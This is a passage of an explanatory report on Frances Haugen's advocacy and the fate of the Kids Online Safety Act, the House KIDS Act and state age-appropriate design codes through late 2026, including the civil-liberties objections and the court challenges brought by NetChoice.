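After the first bill lapsed, Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced a new version in 2023. The Commerce Committee approved it that July, but LGBTQ and civil-liberties groups feared it would lead platforms to censor material young people need. The sponsors changed the text several times in response, for example to protect suicide hotlines and LGBTQ youth centres.

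By 15 February 2024, the day Haugen testified in Vermont, KOSA had 62 co-sponsors in the 100-member Senate. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2024), the sponsors' announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, also listed the technology companies Microsoft, Snap and X among the bill's new supporters. The Senate passed the bill in July by 91 votes to 3.

A House committee approved a version in September, but the full House never voted on it. The Daily Citizen's *Child Safety Advocates Push Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act*, from the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family, attributes this to First Amendment concerns about free speech. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Now Is the Time for Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) blames lobbying led by Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both can be right, since lobbying works best on lawmakers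 who already have doubts. In December the sponsors published a revision that X had helped with, but Congress adjourned in January 2025 and the bill lapsed again.

The sponsors reintroduced KOSA that May. By December 2025 it had 69 co-sponsors, which *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) describes as a veto-proof majority. But no president had threatened to veto the bill, and Senate co-sponsors could not force a House vote.

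In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into its own package, the KIDS Act, and approved it on a party-line vote. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then reached a compromise that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The leadership had used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill received 11 more votes than it needed.

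Pallone called the KIDS Act "a floor, not the ceiling" and said it was meant to leave states free to impose a duty of care. If courts read its clause on state laws that way, Vermont and California could keep the codes Haugen campaigned for, provided the codes survive the First Amendment challenges.

Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the House bill because it lacked a duty of care. On 5 August their committee approved the Senate's KOSA by voice vote. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and sent the bill to the full Senate, but that the House and Senate still had to settle their differences.

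By early December 2026 neither bill had become law. Either the House must accept a duty of care, which it has twice declined to pass, or the Senate sponsors must drop it, though Haugen considers it the most important part of the bill. If the chambers do not agree on one text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

A different measure on children's safety may move first, because senators have put it into an amendment to the annual defence bill. The measure, written by Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026) explains in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that it would also penalise certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material.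 KOSA would instead require platforms to design their products with care before anyone is hurt.

### Her position in autumn 2026

Haugen gave a round of interviews in October 2026, when *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about her disclosures, came out in cinemas. She had been a consultant on the film. She still preferred design changes and more openness about how platforms rank and recommend content. According to Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026), she argued that design changes can often reduce harm without censorship, and she objected to sweeping bans on social media for minors.

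That position differs somewhat from that of campaigners who want a higher minimum age, even though she doubted in 2021 that Instagram could be made safe for a 14-year-old. The two views are compatible if she thinks a ban would do more harm than an imperfect app, or that companies can still fix their apps once the law gives them a reason to.

In *Facebook whistleblower*, Haugen told Connor why she considers transparency so important. Anyone can scrape the paint off a mug and test it for lead, she said, but Meta was the first company to bring an "intangible, personalised product" to such a scale. Outsiders cannot test a feed this way, so they depend on what the company discloses or its employees leak.

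She has extended the argument about employees to artificial intelligence. According to the headline of WKNO's 7 October radio interview, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), she sees support for whistleblowers as the most promising way to restrain AI. In an interview with Cadwalladr that week, *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'* (2026), she said, "It's not free to keep a secret", and added that people are human beings and citizens before they are employees.

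Her own case supports this only in part. She showed lawmakers research they could not otherwise have seen, and within months they were writing bills. Five years later, Congress has not enacted any of them, so protecting whistleblowers may be necessary but not enough.

### The states' settlement with Meta

Two months before the interview, Meta agreed to its multibillion-dollar settlement with the states. Cadwalladr, a journalist who has long investigated Facebook, is therefore too bleak when she writes that "less than nothing" has happened since 2021 to hold the company to account. In *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*, Hagen (2026) calls the settlement a "landmark", although campaigners in Connecticut, which will receive some of the money, still want Congress to pass KOSA.

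The states' case started in November 2021, two months after the Journal began publishing reports on Haugen's disclosures, when a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. They cited the reports about Meta's internal research. Many of them were already worried about Instagram, but the disclosures gave them evidence of what Meta knew.

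It would be a stretch to credit Haugen with the terms of a settlement that came almost five years later, because the states conducted their own investigation and obtained many more of Meta's records. By February 2024 she was relying on their work, citing the attorneys general's court filings before the Vermont committee as evidence that Meta had researched how extreme content keeps children online.

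## What do civil-liberties critics object to, and what are the replies?

Civil-liberties groups' main practical worries about these laws are that platforms will remove lawful speech to avoid legal trouble and that they will check everyone's age. The groups also argue that parts of the laws violate the First Amendment, and courts have agreed about some of California's design code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes both versions of KOSA and wants a privacy law that would protect both adults and children. NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, makes many of the same arguments in court, but its members also have a commercial interest in avoiding regulation.

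### Would platforms remove lawful speech?

In August 2026, EFF argued against the Senate's KOSA that a company's safest response would be to remove a discussion or close the forum if someone could later claim that the discussion contributed to a teenager's eating disorder or drug use. Teenagers could then lose the places where people help one another recover from the conditions the bill lists.

Suppose a 15-year-old with an eating disorder searches for help and joins a recovery forum on a large platform. Most posts are encouraging, but some describe relapses in detail, including what the members stopped eating. KOSA's duty of care would not require the platform to stop her from searching for the forum. But the platform recommends more threads and sends alerts about new posts, and these probably count as design features because they encourage her to spend more time there. If she gets worse,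 the FTC could argue that the company should have foreseen that.

The company could keep the forum and limit the alerts, which would change only the design. It could also pay moderators to separate posts about recovery from posts that encourage starvation. Or it could stop recommending anything about eating disorders to minors, which would be much cheaper. A girl who already knew about the forum could still find it then, but others might never learn that it exists.

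Haugen's own account of the industry suggests that companies are more likely to choose the cheap option. A company that puts revenue before safety will probably also choose the least expensive way to comply, and it loses almost nothing when a teenager can't find a support group. Closing the forum to everyone seems less likely, because adults use it too and the duty concerns only minors.

LGBTQ groups had a related fear that young people could lose support online, where many of them discuss depression or anxiety. An official who thought conversations about gender identity made teenagers anxious might have used the duty of care to press platforms to hide those conversations.

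The sponsors responded in February 2024 by tying the duty to design features and leaving its enforcement to the FTC, so that state attorneys general could not each interpret it differently. The LGBTQ organisations GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project then dropped their opposition, but EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Fight for the Future, another digital rights group, remained opposed. The December 2024 revision that X helped with barred enforcement based on users' viewpoints. It also limited the depression and anxiety covered to cases with clinically diagnosable symptoms related to compulsive use. The sponsors kept both changes in the 2025 bill.

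These amendments protect LGBTQ support groups more than the eating-disorder forum, because the bill does not narrow its coverage of eating disorders as it does for depression and anxiety. EFF also objects that elected attorneys general would enforce KOSA, but under the 2025 text they could not enforce the duty of care, the part that worries EFF most.

Supporters also reply, more broadly, that these laws regulate design and not content. Jackson and Cunningham (2023), in *Big Tech Should Embrace California's Age Appropriate Design Code*, made this argument for California's act, which Cunningham co-wrote, and compared it to rules requiring seat belts in cars. The distinction works well for a midnight alert, which can wake a child whatever it is about. It works less well for recommendations, because whether they do harm depends largely on what is recommended. A feed full of gardening videos,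 for example, is unlikely to contribute to an eating disorder.

The House text avoids the eating-disorder problem by leaving that harm out. It also removes the duty of care, which Joe Mullin, writing for EFF (2026), called "a significant change". But it would still require platforms to have policies that address the "sale or use" of drugs and alcohol, and Mullin asked whether a 15-year-old could still post that she was worried about a friend's drinking. In a letter to House members, *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026), the ACLU warned that an algorithm might remove information about recovering from addiction because it shares keywords with posts that encourage drinking.

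Mullin also objected that the House bill protects encryption in some provisions but not in the requirement to address harms, leaving it unclear what a company should do about private messages it cannot read. However, the bill requires only "reasonable" policies. A policy that banned drug sales but allowed talk of recovery would seem to qualify. A company could also argue that it need not break its own encryption, but it would have to take the legal risk before learning whether a court agreed.

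### Would everyone have to prove their age?

Both versions of KOSA specify that platforms need not verify ages. Mullin called the House's disclaimer "hollow", because many of the bill's obligations apply when a platform "knows or should have known" that a user is under 17. Regulators and courts would decide afterwards what the company should have known. To be safe, the company would have to check ages beforehand, and it cannot identify minors without checking adults too. The Senate's standard includes knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, so it leaves companies similarly unsure.

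The ACLU pointed out that some adults have no valid identification or lack the digital skills to prove their age, and would lose access to lawful speech. Others might avoid sensitive subjects for fear that a data breach would expose what they read. Companies can estimate age from faces or behaviour instead, but Mullin says these systems fail more often for people of colour, people with disabilities, and trans and nonbinary people.

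Haugen expected this objection when she testified to a committee in Vermont in 2024. She said companies would claim that they needed "a giant database of IDs", but that there were "10 or 15 different ways" to find children online. Each might be only "95% precise", she said, but together they could find "all the kids".

A calculation shows when that would work. Suppose a platform has 10 million minors and 90 million adults, and each signal flags 95% of the minors but also 5% of the adults. Suppose also that the signals' errors are independent.

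| The platform treats a user as a minor if | Minors found | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single signal flags the user | 9.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Either of two signals does | About 10.0 million | 8.8 million |
| Both of two signals do | 9.0 million | 0.2 million |
| At least three of five signals do | About 10.0 million | 0.1 million |

With one signal, almost a third of the people flagged are adults, because adults far outnumber minors. Accepting either of two signals finds nearly every minor but flags almost as many adults as minors. Requiring both signals avoids flagging most of those adults but misses almost a million minors. The last row is much better, since the platform would miss about 12,000 minors and wrongly flag about 104,000 adults. So Haugen is right that several imperfect signals can make a good test, if they are independent.

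In practice, the signals used to estimate a user's age are not independent. A teacher who follows school accounts and watches cartoons with her own children may appear young on several signals at once. If five signals all made the same mistakes, combining them would be no more accurate than using one. Errors would also cluster around the age limit, since 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds behave much alike online.

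The 5% error rate for adults is also only one reading of "95% precise". In statistics, precision means the share of flagged users who are minors. On that reading, a signal that correctly flagged 9.5 million minors would wrongly flag only half a million adults, but the figure would not measure how many minors the signal missed. Haugen gave no source for the 95% figure.

Her method also intrudes on privacy, because to use these signals a company would have to analyse what all its users watch, write and search for. Many platforms already do this for advertising, so the extra intrusion may be smaller than if they collected passports. But it is awkward for a law meant to limit the profiling of children to encourage companies to profile everyone. Adults whom the system mistook for children would also need a way to correct it, and a company might then ask them for an identity document after all.

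California's code lets a business avoid age estimation by giving every user the protections meant for children. Making accounts private by default would barely inconvenience most adults, since they could change the setting. But companies may prefer to estimate ages because strict limits on data for everyone would reduce their advertising revenue. This option also doesn't work for parental controls, which require a platform to know which accounts belong to children.

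Vermont's code requires "proportionate age assurance". In its November 2026 lawsuit, NetChoice argues that the rules do not define the term clearly or protect a company that chooses one method over another, Sugue reports. The complaint is reasonable, and legislators could address it by listing acceptable methods and banning companies from using the data they collect to check age for anything else.

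### California's code in court

NetChoice sued California in 2022, before the state's code took effect. The following April, Haugen joined the privacy group EPIC, the campaign group Reset Tech and former government officials in a friend-of-the-court brief, a submission from people outside the case. EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center, Reset Tech, Frances Haugen* (2023) supported the state. According to MediaPost's *Watchdogs Urge Judge To Uphold California Kids' Online Safety Law*, the brief argued that a platform "would not have to remove or even demote any content" and could show users whatever it liked as long as it did not use children's data to target them.

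Judge Beth Labson Freeman disagreed and blocked the whole act in September 2023. Her order repeatedly cited legal scholar Eric Goldman's brief against age estimation, according to a Mondaq article by the lawyers who co-wrote the brief. Goldman calls California's code a "segregate-and-suppress law" in *Challenge to Maryland's "Kid Code" Survives Motion to Dismiss*.

California appealed, and that December Haugen joined a second brief for the state, led by the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2023). Although the Trevor Project was willing to drop its opposition to KOSA, it joined Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, in a brief against California's code.

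In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the injunction against the impact assessments and the provisions tied to them. The judges thought that requiring companies to assess and reduce the risk of harmful material made them express opinions about content and act on those opinions. In a press release, NetChoice said the requirement would have turned companies into "roving censors". This part of the ruling undermines the brief Haugen had joined, because a company that must reduce children's exposure to harmful content has a reason to remove or demote it.

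The judges sent most of the other questions back to Freeman because of *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided that July. Under *Moody*, someone who challenges a law on its face, rather than a particular use of it, must examine everything the law applies to and show that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to the legitimate ones. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the ruling but noted that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

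Freeman blocked the whole act again on 13 March 2025. This time she reasoned that a business could not tell whether children were likely to use its service without looking at its content, such as cartoons or music. The entire act therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

The Ninth Circuit reversed much of that decision on 12 March 2026. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, pointed out that the act covers a business that meets any one of six indicators, and that some of these depend only on who uses the service. The act could cover a ride-hailing or payment app because many teenagers use it, even if the app publishes nothing. NetChoice had not shown how the act would affect such businesses.

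The court also lifted the injunction against the age-estimation requirement. The requirement's wording does not restrict content, and businesses can avoid it by giving all users the protections meant for children. California had also offered evidence of acceptable methods that need no additional data. The ruling helps Haugen's argument for checking age without documents, but the judges decided only that NetChoice had not proved its case. They did not decide how accurate the methods are.

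NetChoice did better with its argument that parts of the law were too vague. The court kept the injunction against four restrictions on the use of children's data and against the ban on manipulative interfaces. The state gave sexual exploitation as an example of a "materially detrimental" use of data, but the judges thought the difficult cases were "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". They also could not see how a company would apply the "best interests of children" standard. A family court applies a similar standard after hearing about one child, whereas a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service.

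Freeman had found that the act's limits on how companies use children's data probably did not violate the First Amendment. The brief's central argument, that a state may impose such limits, therefore held up better than its claim about the act as a whole. The data rules failed because California had worded them badly.

The ruling leaves the act weak on protecting children's sleep, where Haugen's argument is strongest. If an app sends a 14-year-old an alert at 12:30 a.m., California cannot currently enforce either the assessment requirement or the ban on detrimental uses of data. EPIC argues that the legislature could remove the vague terms and keep the substance of the rules, and that the codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use those terms.

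The case has gone back to Freeman. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in March that California had agreed to pause enforcement temporarily when NetChoice last renewed its challenge. If that happens again, even the provisions that survived could remain unenforced for some time.

### Other rulings and KOSA

Maryland's code has remained in force while NetChoice challenges it. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland 'Kids Code'* (2025) reports that Judge Richard Bennett let the case proceed in November 2025 but left the law in effect. MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Bennett allowed NetChoice to add a claim that the code burdens interstate commerce, but did not decide whether the code is constitutional.

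South Carolina's code would be a more direct test for KOSA. It requires "reasonable care" to prevent harms that include compulsive usage and severe emotional distress (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It took effect when the governor signed it on 5 February 2026. NetChoice sued four days later and asked for a preliminary injunction in March. It argues that under the code, websites must either censor broad categories of speech or make users submit sensitive personal information (NetChoice, 2026).

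Courts have disagreed about laws that restrict children's access to social media. A federal judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits in February 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). In June, another judge blocked Nebraska's requirements for age verification and parental consent, which are separate from the state's design code. The judge did not block a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

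States have had more success on appeal. ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026) reports a ruling that month in favor of Ohio's parental-consent law. In October the Eleventh Circuit let Georgia and Florida enforce their limits on children's social media accounts (Manins, 2026, *Georgia can limit minors' social media accounts, judges say*; Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*).

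Writing on Techdirt, Mike Masnick says the majority in the Ohio ruling repeated horror stories about social media and ignored evidence that the picture is more complicated (Masnick and Gellis, 2026). Still, a court that lets a state require a parent's consent before children use a platform would probably also accept a rule that makes their accounts private by default, which is much less restrictive.

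KOSA would have some advantages over the state laws. NetChoice's claim that states are interfering with interstate commerce would not apply to a federal statute. *Moody* would also make it hard to block the whole law in advance, so companies might have to challenge particular uses of it. And KOSA names specific disorders and defines compulsive usage, which is clearer than forbidding harm to "well-being". But another Holland & Knight briefing, from April 2026, lists "compulsive usage" among the terms that industry groups attack as vague.

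KOSA's exceptions for news and sports sites may also create legal problems, because several trial judges have treated similar distinctions in state laws as content-based discrimination. Those rulings carry less weight now that Ohio and Georgia have won on appeal.

The duty of care's chances in court would depend heavily on how the FTC used it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some limits on design features may not restrict speech, in which case a court asks only whether the law has a conceivable rational basis. The law would have a good chance of meeting that test in a case about midnight alerts. A case about recommending posts on eating disorders would be much riskier, because the government would have to argue that the content of the posts made the feature harmful.

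The industry still objects to the narrower House bill. Zach Lilly of NetChoice told Roll Call that the bill was "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's but would fail the First Amendment test because it still treats legal speech as inherently harmful.
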